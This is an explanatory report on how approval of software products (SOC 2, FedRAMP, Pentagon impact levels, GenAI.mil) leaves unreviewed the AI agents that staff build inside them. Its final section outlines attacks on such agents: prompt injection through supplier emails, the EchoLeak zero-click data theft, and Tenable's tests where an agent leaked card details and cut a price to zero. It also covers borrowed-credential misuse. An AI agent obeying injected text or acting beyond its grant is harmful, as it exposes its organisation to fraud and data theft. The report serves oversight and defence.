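# Why approving a software product no longer bounds the AI agents built inside it

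## What does approving a software product establish?

Product approval is a decision by an organisation or government, after a review, that its staff may use a particular piece of software. Banks, hospitals, universities and ministries all approve software in some form. Most now rent their software as a service, which means the program runs on the vendor's computers and the customer's data goes there too. A careless vendor can leak the salaries and bank details of ten thousand people, so someone, usually in a security or procurement office, checks the vendor first. Staff then choose from a list of products that have passed.

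Many products on those lists have recently added an agent builder, a feature that lets users create AI agents, usually by describing them in ordinary language. An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps, such as reading files, sending messages or changing records. Once an organisation has approved an office suite with an agent builder, employees can create agents that no reviewer has looked at, unless an administrator has switched the feature off. A large employer may end up with thousands of them. How much the original approval establishes about those agents depends on what the reviewers were checking.

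### One product through review

Suppose a company of 2,000 people wants to hand its payroll to an outside service. Its security team first sends the vendor a questionnaire, often a long one based on an industry template. The team asks where the servers are, who can log in to them, whether the vendor encrypts data in storage and in transit, how quickly it will report a breach, and which subcontractors see customer data. The obvious weakness of this method is that the vendor answers for itself, so the reviewers also want evidence from an outsider.

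In the United States, approval usually relies on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria published by the accountants' professional body. Security is always among the criteria. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Careful readers check the exceptions the auditor found, then the less well-known list of controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's own controls to work, such as closing the accounts of people who have left. The auditor does not check whether the customer operates these controls.

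ISO 27001, the international counterpart, works differently. An accredited body certifies that a firm has a management system for information security, meaning that the firm identifies its risks, picks controls, assigns them owners and audits itself. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between, and covers whatever part of the business the firm put forward. Pivot Point Security (2021), a consultancy, advised companies in a hurry to consider a reduced scope for their first certificate and to widen it each year. This is legitimate, but a buyer who sees the certificate but doesn't read the scope statement may be relying on an audit of a different product.

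Meanwhile the lawyers settle the data-protection terms. These specify what the vendor may do with the payroll data, which subcontractors may handle it, which countries it may be stored in, and when the vendor must delete it. Buyers of AI products commonly also want the vendor to promise not to train its models on their data.

Reviewers have to decide which components their review covers, a scope that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the system boundary or authorization boundary. NIST's glossary defines the *system boundary* as all the components that an official is to authorize, excluding separately authorized systems to which they connect. For the payroll service, the boundary would include the vendor's application, its database and the servers they run on. It would exclude the company's bank and personnel database, which exchange data with the service but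 are assumed to have their own reviews. In a passage quoted by Pivot Point Security, NIST called finding the right boundary one of the most challenging problems for system owners.

A manager then approves the product, rejects it, or approves it with conditions, such as allowing only finance staff to use it and keeping medical information out of it. Every year or so, the reviewers collect the latest audit report, ask the vendor what has changed, and renew the approval. They review the product sooner if the vendor has a breach or changes owners. The vendor keeps releasing new versions between reviews, and few customers review each one.

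### The US government's version

US federal agencies follow roughly the same process, with more documentation and firmer rules about who is responsible for the risk. An authorization to operate (ATO) is the formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a senior official makes that decision using a package that contains a summary, a security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a plan for dealing with known weaknesses. The stated purpose is accountability. An ATO therefore records that a responsible person judged the risk acceptable, which is a weaker claim than a finding that the system is safe.

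Many agencies use the same cloud services, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists so that they can share one assessment instead of each auditing the same vendor from scratch. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), states that the program's primary purpose is to help agencies choose cloud services with suitable safeguards for the information those services process. Agencies must generally accept the assessment as adequate. The agency rules in FedRAMP (2026) bar them from demanding further evidence from a certified vendor unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need for it.

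A "FedRAMP authorization" was never a blanket acceptance of risk for every agency, although far too many people inside and outside government believed it was, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. The rules that took effect in July 2026 rename it a certification and replace the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes A to D. They also open a newer route to certification, called 20x, to all cloud vendors. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says this route will provide clearer and more measurable evidence.

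The risk decision stays with the agency. FedRAMP tells agencies to authorize the agency system that uses a cloud service, and never to issue an ATO for the service by itself. The agency must also review the vendor's secure configuration guide and choose its settings accordingly, and it should read the vendor's continuing reports for changes that affect the risk. FedRAMP suggests that the agency ask, before it starts, whether it can restrict features it has not approved. This division of labour is sensible if both sides do their part, but a March 2026 report from the Council of the Inspectors General, which FedRAMP cites, highlights many failures by agencies to meet their responsibilities in using cloud services.

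The shared assessment covers a set of resources that the vendor defines and maintains. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the vendor identifies every resource likely to handle federal customers' data or to affect its confidentiality (whether the wrong people can read it), integrity (whether someone can improperly alter it) or availability (whether it is there when needed). An assessor who examines those resources this autumn cannot examine an agent that a clerk will build next spring.

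The Defense Department adds a scheme of its own, which sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold and by the harm that would follow from losing control of it. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, sets out the levels:

| Impact Level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity |
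| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI): not classified, but subject to legal or policy safeguards |
| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |

Under that guide, a vendor seeking Level 5 had to meet FedRAMP's High baseline and additional defence controls. Its service might then support a community of federal or purely defence customers, with most defence users connecting through department-approved gateways. DISA grants a provisional authorization to the specific service, never to the vendor as a whole. Unless an ATO already exists for the whole department, a unit that wants to use the service then needs its own official to issue an ATO accepting the risk to the unit's information.

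Under the guide, a unit that rents computing infrastructure or a development platform and builds an application on it must prepare an assessment of what it has built. For finished software, the official accepts the risk of hosting the unit's information there. DISA concedes that the line between platforms and finished software is not sharp, since some platforms are mostly complete applications in which the customer can adjust only the interface. An office product with an agent builder is also hard to classify, because vendors sell it as finished software but users build agents with it.

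ChatGPT's admission to the Pentagon shows how much work an approval can involve. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the department's internal portal for AI tools. In June a company official still expected deployment in early July, but it came on 31 August. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), engineers had to build an environment separate from the commercial product. A former defence official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". It involved finding computing capacity, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model would draw on and anticipating what people would ask of it. The official said that while DISA builds such an environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model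 might get out.

After this testing, ChatGPT Mil was accredited for CUI at Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest authorization for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The testing was serious, and the testers clearly considered the model as well as the servers, but the level itself describes an environment and the grade of information that may go into it. When the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department, launched the portal, it announced that certification for CUI and Level 5 made the tools "secure for operational use", which is a broader claim than the level supports. The Navy has kept its own restriction. Its guidance authorizes GenAI.mil for CUI but forbids staff to enter personally identifiable or protected health information, according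 to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026). ChatGPT Mil also arrived with custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up for themselves, so some of what people would run on it did not exist when the testers finished.

### The fixed-function assumption

Corporate and government reviewers check much the same things: where the software runs, how the vendor encrypts data, who can access it, whether one customer could see another's records, and how the vendor responds when something goes wrong. An approval is useful on these matters because part of the evidence comes from outsiders and the vendor can lose the approval. DISA, for example, can revoke a provisional authorization if the vendor stops meeting its security duties.

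Reviewers also assume, though they seldom need to write it down, that a product's functions are known when they review it and that people decide how to use them. We can call this the fixed-function assumption. It is close to true for payroll software. The program calculates pay, withholds tax, prints payslips and files returns, and the manual lists every function. A dishonest clerk can still pay an employee who does not exist, but an auditor can foresee that fraud, and the company can require a second signature.

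Spreadsheets fit the assumption less well. Approving a spreadsheet program establishes that the vendor is sound and the program reasonably secure, but nothing about the workbook a junior analyst builds in it to value a bond portfolio. That workbook is in effect a new program, with its own mistakes. Scripting tools fit the assumption even less well, because a script can delete files, send mail or call another system while running unattended.

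Organisations reasonably tolerate this. Writing scripts takes some skill, which limits how many people do it. More importantly, a script follows the steps its author wrote, so a colleague can read all its instructions beforehand to learn what it will do, though they may misread them. With an agent, the model chooses the steps as it works, and the written instructions may be only three sentences about the result somebody wants.

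Federal AI policies still rest partly on the older view of product approval. The Interior Department's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, issued in February 2026 by its chief AI officer, McMaster, restricts sensitive data to AI tools inside an approved "trust boundary". McMaster writes that even the most secure environment cannot protect users from misusing what a model produces, so the policy relies on human judgement about the output. That safeguard works best when a person reads the output before anything happens. The policy also places agents among the special-purpose uses that typically require a developer's skills, but agent builders are meant to make those skills unnecessary.

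In *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, the Agriculture Department's chief data and AI officer, Alvares (2025), listed several problems with reviewing commercial software that contains generative AI: limited resources to read the terms of service, inadequate assessment of guardrails, too little testing of the software's limitations, and difficulty finding out which model a vendor had used. The department planned to spend the 2026 fiscal year identifying which of its systems with an ATO contained AI. Its red teams, volunteers who try to get around an AI product's safeguards before release, had found major and minor problems that traditional IT governance and testing had overlooked. This is one department's account of itself, but it is direct evidence that a system can hold a valid ATO while its owners are unsure whether it contains AI.

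Some agencies now examine uses of AI as well as products. The General Services Administration, which buys and runs services for the rest of the government, has a committee that can review every AI request, and it requires staff to re-register each use every year (Whitman, 2025, *AI strategies and compliance plan*).

### Which limits follow from approval?

Suppose a company has separately reviewed and approved its personnel database and an office suite that includes an agent builder. A benefits officer types a few lines asking for an agent that will read the benefits mailbox, look up whoever has written in, answer simple questions and correct the address of anyone who has moved. The officer is now the agent's maker, the user who builds it, as distinct from colleagues who may later use it. The agent needs connectors to reach the mailbox and the personnel records. Connectors are ready-made links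 through which an app or agent reads from or writes to another system. Neither review covered an agent that connects the two products and decides, message by message, what to look up and what to send to whom.

The product's approval establishes a limit on this agent if that limit would hold for every agent a permitted user could build there, whatever instructions the user typed. Several limits meet this condition. While the data stays inside the suite, it sits on servers that reviewers know about, the vendor encrypts it, and the vendor's other customers cannot read it. The vendor also may not train models on the data if the contract forbids it. If the company approved the suite on condition that administrators block email to outside addresses, and they have done so, no agent can use the suite to email those addresses.

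Approving the office suite leaves open much of what the benefits officer's manager would want to know about the agent. It does not establish whether the agent may open records other than the sender's, whether it can change a bank account number as well as an address, or whether it acts with the officer's own access rights or a narrower set. Nor does it establish what the agent will do with an email that contains instructions addressed to it, or who answers for the agent once the officer has moved to another job. Two agents built in the same suite could differ on every one of these points. The question is therefore which limits on an agent's behaviour follow from the product's approval, and which must be set and enforced elsewhere.

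## How do users create agents inside approved products, and how many are there?

The person who makes an agent is the first to set many of the limits that the product's approval leaves open, and does so by filling in a form in an agent builder. The form covers what the agent should do, what it may read, which other systems it may use and who else may use it. Microsoft promises users of its Agent Builder a working agent "in just a few minutes", which is probably right for a simple one.

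### Building an invoice agent

An accounts clerk at a company that has approved Microsoft 365 might want an agent to take over processing the invoices that suppliers email. For each invoice, the agent would find the contract, check the price and mark the invoice in the payment system as ready to pay. Copilot Studio, the most powerful of Microsoft's builders for people who are not professional developers, can produce such an agent. Microsoft's beginner course *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* has learners set up an agent that starts work when an email reaches a monitored inbox.

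The clerk first needs a Copilot Studio licence and a suitable role, such as Environment Maker, in one of the company's workspaces, according to Microsoft's *Manage user access and permissions for agents*. If the company pays by usage, Microsoft's licensing terms let an administrator restrict building to members of one security group. Administrators can easily miss that users can get around these controls with a trial licence. By default, users can sign themselves up for one, according to *Creating Copilot Studio Agents Without an M365 Copilot Premium License* (2026), a practitioner's guide, and an administrator has to disable that option separately.

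The clerk then writes the agent's instructions in three sentences: "When an invoice arrives, find the supplier's contract and compare the prices. If they agree, mark the invoice ready to pay. If they don't, email me." These instructions don't cover a supplier who has two contracts, sends a credit note, or mentions at the foot of the email that its bank account has changed. A new colleague would ask the clerk what to do in such cases. The agent's model will pick an action each time without checking with the clerk, who may not find out what it was until later.

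The clerk then adds *knowledge*, which is what vendors call material that an agent reads but does not change. The sensible choice is the folder of supplier contracts. Some makers will instead choose the finance department's whole site, because it takes about as much effort and saves them from adding more folders later.

To let the agent update payment records as well as read contracts, the clerk adds a connector to the payment system and selects the actions the agent may take through it, in this case looking up an invoice and changing its status. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2024) already advertised thousands of ready-made connectors. The company may have a data policy, an administrator's rule on which connectors makers may use and which they may combine. If the policy blocks the payment connector, the clerk cannot finish the agent. Data policies also affect which triggers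 a maker can choose, according to the tutorial site SPGuides.

An agent without a trigger starts only when somebody types a request. An event trigger starts it when something happens in another system. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes how to set one up. The clerk picks the event, signs in to the mailbox and narrows the conditions, for instance to emails with an attachment. When a matching email arrives, the trigger sends the agent a *payload*, which is text describing the event, plus any standing instructions the clerk has added. The model uses the payload and the agent's own instructions to choose which actions to take. Triggers work only in generative orchestration, Microsoft's name for the mode in which the model makes this choice.

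The trigger uses the account with which the clerk signed in to the mailbox, because Microsoft accepts only the maker's own account there. The agent's actions need credentials too. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, another practitioner's guide, explains that an unattended agent cannot pause and ask someone to log in, so every tool it calls must work with credentials supplied beforehand. Unless the company has set up a separate account for the purpose, those credentials are the clerk's, and the agent makes its changes in the payment system under the clerk's name and with the clerk's access rights. Before publication, Microsoft warns the maker that people who use the agent may reach data and systems they are not authorized to use.

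Microsoft tells makers to test a trigger before they publish. The clerk can send in a sample invoice, replay that event to the agent and see a map of the steps it takes. This is a useful check, but testing with one tidy invoice doesn't show how the agent will handle messy ones.

The last choice is who may run the agent. Makers in Copilot Studio can share an agent with a limited group for testing. To offer it to the whole company, they submit it to the organisation's catalogue, and an administrator reviews its data sources and actions before approving or rejecting it, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. This approval governs whether colleagues can find and install the agent. The invoice agent needs only the clerk's inbox, so the clerk may never have a reason to ask for approval.

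### What the different builders allow

Microsoft divides its agents into two broad kinds. A *declarative agent* uses Copilot's model with the maker's instructions added, and runs only when a user starts it. A *custom engine agent* can use a different model, and its maker can set it to act without a user starting it. Ordinary staff can encounter both kinds in the same approved suite, along with three different tools for building agents.

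| Builder | Who can build by default | What an agent can reach | Can it run unattended? | What an administrator can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agents | Users with a Copilot licence, or users in companies that have enabled pay-as-you-go billing | Selected files, folders and sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system | No | Who may use agents; access to the underlying files |
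| Agent Builder | Users with a Copilot licence, or users in companies that have enabled pay-as-you-go billing | SharePoint, Teams, email, public websites, and outside data through enabled connectors | No | Who may use agents; sharing across the organisation; connectors |
| Copilot Studio | Users with a licence and a workspace role; others can start a trial themselves | Other business systems and other agents, through connectors and automation | Yes | Who may build; trials; connectors and triggers; entry to the catalogue |
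| Google's Agent Designer on GenAI.mil | All three million personnel | "Various data sources", not itemised at launch | Not specified at launch | Not specified at launch |

A SharePoint agent is little more than a search assistant for one collection of documents. It has no actions or external connections, according to *Evaluating Your Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Options* (2026), and the maker supplies a name, a description and some instructions. Makers need a licence and permission to edit the site, according to Northwestern University's *Copilot Agents, Developer Tools, Sharing/Publishing and Message Consumption*.

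Agent Builder also lets a maker attach up to four public websites, up to five Teams chats, SharePoint folders or sites, and uploaded files as sources, within Microsoft's published limits. The agent can generate images and run code to analyse data. The maker can describe the agent in conversation and let Agent Builder write the instructions. Since spring 2026, makers have also been able to save an existing Copilot conversation as an agent with a few clicks, according to *Building Smarter Agents*, a presentation by a Microsoft engineer (Goldie, 2026).

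Who can see the files behind a shared agent depends on how its maker added them. If the maker points the agent at a SharePoint folder, colleagues get answers only from files they could already open, but if the maker uploads the same files from a laptop, everyone who receives the agent gets them too. An accounts clerk could easily be unaware of this difference, which Goldie mentions in one line of one slide.

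Microsoft's default setting lets all users use agents, but an administrator can limit access to selected groups or block it for everyone. A separate setting controls sharing, though its "No users" option still lets people share agents directly with specific individuals. According to Microsoft's page on agent settings, the sharing setting covers only agents from Agent Builder. Billing also limits access. Agents that read shared company data are off by default for staff who have only the free version of Copilot Chat, because Microsoft charges for these agents by usage. A company that turns on pay-as-you-go billing to save on licences may therefore let more people build or run such agents, perhaps without involving its security team.

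The examples in Microsoft's training material are more ambitious than the invoice agent. In one, from a course on event triggers, an agent responds when a new employee is added to a database by sending a welcome message, creating a task list and granting access to systems. Many companies would normally want a person to approve that access.

Salesforce, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic also sell tools for building agents, and a large organisation may well have approved several of them, each with its own settings. On GenAI.mil, for example, users can now build with OpenAI's custom GPTs as well as Google's Agent Designer. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use ChatGPT Mil for repeatable jobs such as filling out travel forms.

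### GenAI.mil

The best-documented large deployment is the Pentagon's. Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026, three months after the portal opened. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) suggested using agents to draft award submissions and notes for meetings, or to break a project into a checklist. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all three million personnel could build agents with "absolutely no coding experience needed" and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". The announcement mentions no review between building an agent and sharing it.

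An official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April users had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions. Its article, *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, puts the launch less than five weeks earlier. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had about 11. Most probably had fewer, since a popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week. If 100 popular agents had 5,000 sessions each, they would account for nearly half the total, and the rest would average about six. The official also put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, below the average of 220,000 for 1.1 million sessions over five weeks. Some of the early use was presumably people trying the new feature.

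The most popular agents did standard staff work, such as drafting reports on lessons learned or formal estimates of what an operation would require. A person was supposed to review each draft before submitting it. Others described images in writing or analysed financial data. These examples are weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents that only their makers use.

The agents had an ATO at Impact Level 5, which the official who spoke to Breaking Defense took as proof of "rigorous security controls for handling DoW information". That is a fair answer about information security but a weak one about what 103,000 different sets of instructions might lead a model to do. The official added that a framework "defines clear operational boundaries" for the agents, but did not describe the boundaries. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised a test team that was working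 on how to evaluate workflows containing AI. He also told the same conference, "I'm on team 'Go Fast.'" A colleague, Andrew Mapes, argued that the military could not take a slower approach when its adversaries were moving quickly.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, compared the risk to that of a web browser. Staff can use a browser to look up things the department forbids, and policies deal with that, he argued, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that drafts a job description, but not for one like the invoice agent, which keeps changing records while its maker is away. The public descriptions of Agent Designer don't make clear whether users can build that kind of agent there. Michael also said that 50,000 people, about one in thirty of the 1.5 million users he cited, had signed up for training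 and that there was a waiting list.

The Chief Digital and AI Office has a project called Enterprise Agents, which its site describes as "building the playbook for rapid and secure AI agent development and deployment" (CDAO). The wording suggests that personnel were building agents in very large numbers before the playbook was finished.

Later figures for the number of agents are harder to reconcile. On 23 April Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Glassman also described the staff as "pressurized to use it", so some may have built an agent just to have built one. About a week later, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* referred to "hundreds of thousands of agents". The department's AI office used the same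 phrase on 23 June (CDAO (2026)). Neither release gives an exact number or defines an agent.

The figure of more than half a million comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page from late 2026 that Google sponsored. According to the same page, users built over 40,000 agents in the first week, when the department's AI chief had expected a handful. No official release gives the half-million figure, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. If users built 40,000 agents in the first week and 103,000 by mid-April, they added about 16,000 a week after that first week. At that rate, the total would have passed half a million in October. It would have been only about 140,000 at the start of May, so the department's "hundreds of thousands" was probably premature then, though it would have been accurate by late June.

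The half-million agents are easy to confuse with the department's half-million "power users", people who rely on the portal almost daily. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that a senior official estimated in September that about 500,000 of the portal's 1.7 million users were in this group. The article still put the number of agents at 100,000, citing a statement from earlier in the year. User counts are also imprecise. Michael had described all 1.5 million users as using AI every day, three times the later estimate of near-daily users. Within days of the 1.7 million figure, another report said the portal had attracted more than two million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). At the September conference, the department's AI chief said it was looking at how to change its approach to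 integrating agents, but the concern Harper reports is a shortage of computing capacity.

### Figures from other organisations

Most figures for the wider economy come from firms that sell ways of finding or controlling AI. The figures may be right, but the firms' commercial interest is a good reason to check what they counted. The GenAI.mil numbers have been used for marketing too. Defense One's *Why the DOW’s 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower*, sponsored by ServiceNow, uses the count to promote ServiceNow's product for overseeing agents.

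Reco, an AI security vendor, reported in August 2026 that 80% of AI tools in large enterprises had no IT oversight, and that smaller firms had an estimated 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, Reco used anonymised records of activity at large enterprises, data on public servers that connect agents to other systems, and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The enterprises are probably Reco's customers and may not be typical, because companies that already suspect a problem have more reason to buy a product that looks for one. It's also unclear how activity at large enterprises could support the estimate for smaller firms.

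More importantly, a count of unsanctioned tools leaves out agents built inside approved products. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot adds to Reco's count, but the clerk who builds the invoice agent in Copilot Studio doesn't, because the company approved Copilot Studio. A company could eliminate every unsanctioned tool and still have thousands of agents that nobody has reviewed. It might even have more than before if staff moved their work from the banned tools into the approved one.

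In a survey by Veeam, which sells data protection software, 67% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa reported that employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track, and 70% that automated AI workflows were handling sensitive data without full oversight. In Germany the figures were 79% and 81%, according to *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* (Gibson, 2026). The survey is decent evidence that many managers have noticed the problem, but these are percentages of organisations, based on what their leaders believe, so they don't show how many agents exist. A company with one untracked workflow would count the same as a company with ten thousand. The question also doesn't separate approved products from unapproved ones.

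Goldie ended the presentation on Agent Builder with a forecast from IDC, a market research firm, that there will be more than one billion active agents by 2029. An organisation can ignore this number when deciding what to do about its own agents.

### What a count leaves out

Even an accurate count would add together very different things. Microsoft uses the term "agent" for a conversation that someone saved to reuse its wording, and also for an assistant that answers questions about a folder of travel policies. Neither can change a record or send a message, and neither does anything until a person opens it. Many such agents are saved prompts, and their main risk is an answer that is wrong or reveals too much. That can still do damage, particularly if the maker has uploaded the wrong file, but a person sees the answer before anything else happens.

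The invoice agent also counts as one agent, though it might handle 200 invoices a day and change a payment record for each. That makes it more important to a finance director than a thousand saved prompts. Counting sessions only partly solves this problem. GenAI.mil defines a session as one use by one user. That measure was designed for people opening an assistant, and it's unclear how it would apply to an agent that starts itself whenever an email arrives.

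The useful figures for oversight are how many agents can change something outside the conversation, and how many of those can start without a person. An administrator could estimate these better from agents' connectors, triggers and recent use than from a count of all agents. The public figures for GenAI.mil don't break the total down this way, so outsiders can't tell whether dozens or tens of thousands of its agents can make such changes.

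## How can an agent do things the product's reviewers never examined?

The clerk's invoice agent changes payment records while the clerk is away, and nobody who reviewed Copilot Studio has seen the agent. Five things can take an agent like this beyond what the reviewers examined: its configuration, the authority it gets from its maker, instructions hidden in what it reads, other agents, and continuing to run after its maker has moved on.

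Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated most of these in products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Some products had a flaw that the vendor could fix. Others worked as designed, and the problem was how someone had set up an agent. A more careful product review might catch a flaw, but not a harmful setting that the product permits.

### Configuration

Suppose the company lets makers use 20 connectors. For each one, the maker can leave it off, let the agent read through it, or let the agent read and write. That gives 3^20, or 3,486,784,401, possible settings, without counting differences in the instructions makers write. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, working nonstop, would need about 6,600 years. Microsoft advertises thousands of connectors, far more than the 20 in this example.

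Reviewers don't need to check all 3.5 billion settings, because most are harmless and many of the dangerous ones share a pattern, such as reading from the personnel database and writing to outside email. Twenty connectors make only 380 pairs in which an agent reads from one system and writes to another, and a data policy can forbid the dangerous pairs. But a rule about pairs is too coarse to catch many mistakes. For example, the invoice agent needs permission to change an invoice's status. If that permission also covers the amount and the supplier's bank account, the agent can change those too, and a list of its connectors would not show this.

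Researchers at the security firm Tenable found this problem in a travel agent they had built in Copilot Studio with invented customers and card numbers. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) explains that they gave the agent an action called "get item" so that a customer could see only one reservation at a time. When they asked for several reservations, the agent ran the action several times and returned other people's card details. The agent's permission to edit a booking also covered the price, and the researchers got it to reduce a $1,000 trip to $0. They had written instructions restricting the agent, but these prevented neither result.

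Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to broad permissions and how the agent interprets language, rather than to the platform's code. That seems right, because Copilot Studio gave the agent the permissions that the agent's makers chose, and the makers, who were security professionals, misjudged what those permissions allowed.

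Microsoft (2026) gives a more ordinary example in a post on ten common misconfigurations of agents. A support worker builds a help desk agent, connects it to a company database, and turns off the login requirement because only colleagues will use it. The agent goes live without an alert or a review. By Microsoft's count, it has more than half of the ten misconfigurations. Copilot Studio does warn makers who turn off the login requirement, but they can ignore the warning unless an administrator has removed the option.

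### Borrowed authority

The clerk shares the invoice agent with colleagues so that they can ask whether a supplier's invoice is ready to pay. A warehouse supervisor, who has no access to the payment system, asks what the company's lawyers charged last month. The agent looks up the invoice with the clerk's credentials and answers. The payment system's access controls have worked correctly, since the request came from an account with permission to see the figure.

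In what computer scientists call the *confused deputy* problem, a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The standard example, decades older than AI agents, is a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission could name the billing file as the place to save output, and the compiler would overwrite it. Agents make the problem worse because people can ask them in ordinary words for almost anything, including things their makers never anticipated.

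BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* describes a hypothetical agent that answers questions in Slack, a chat program, about jobs recorded in Jira, a work-tracking system. If the agent uses its maker's credentials and everyone on Slack can reach it, guest contractors with no access to Jira can ask it about those jobs. Researchers at BeyondTrust, which sells access-control tools, report seeing real agents with maker credentials "time and again". Copilot Studio permits this arrangement, so there is no flaw in the product to fix.

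The two companies disagree about whose credentials Copilot Studio uses by default. Microsoft states that tools use the end user's credentials by default, and that makers see a warning if they switch to their own. BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often preselects the maker's credentials. One of its researchers, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, makes the same point in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. Elsewhere in its post, Microsoft acknowledges that the maker's credentials are the default for "certain tools", so the default probably varies from tool to tool, and few accounts clerks will know which default applies to which tool.

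Administrators are getting better controls. In July 2026 Microsoft's roadmap listed a setting that blocks maker-provided credentials, with general release planned for August. Another roadmap entry described a feature, then in development, that would stop people from sharing agents that depend on such credentials. Either would solve the problem with the warehouse supervisor. They help less with the agent's main job, which it does with no user present to supply credentials. The company would have to give the agent its own account, and then somebody would have to decide what that account may do.

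### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* happens when an AI model wrongly treats text in a document, email or web page as instructions. The model receives its maker's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should follow. Older software had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a database command, but programmers largely solved it by keeping commands and data apart. Vendors train models to resist injected instructions and add filters to detect them, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

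Anyone who knows the clerk's email address can send text to the invoice agent. A fraudster could write at the foot of an invoice that the clerk has already agreed to the higher price by phone and that the agent should mark the invoice ready to pay. Most clerks would be suspicious. The model may not follow the note either, but the fraudster can try different wordings with little effort and needs only one to work.

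The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, applied it to an attack on Microsoft's assistant. This kind of theft fails if an agent lacks any one of the three. An agent that reads hostile email but can't send anything out can't leak a contract, and an agent with no private data has nothing worth leaking. If only trusted people supply the text an agent reads, no outsider can tell it to misuse what it has.

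The invoice agent can read private data in the folder of supplier contracts and untrusted text in the supplier's emails. Whether it can also send the private data to outsiders depends on how the clerk set up the email action. The clerk's instructions end with "If they don't, email me." If the clerk fixed the recipient when adding the action, the agent can write only to the clerk. If the model fills in the address each time, an injected instruction could make the agent send a contract to a stranger. Microsoft warns that the model does fill in the address when an agent sends email under generative orchestration. The clerk's three sentences would be the same in both versions, so a colleague reading them could not tell which version was in use.

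An attacker needs even less to commit fraud than to steal data. To get a false invoice approved, they need only a way to put text in front of the agent and an agent that can change the record. Removing every channel the agent could use to send data out would protect the contracts, but the agent could still approve false invoices.

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, which they described as the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. An outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak material from the recipient's work data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several defences in turn, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect injected text. Aim had reported the problem in January and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's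 *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft, quoted in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything.

EchoLeak was a product flaw in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. No maker had misconfigured it, and a thorough enough review of the product might have found the flaw.

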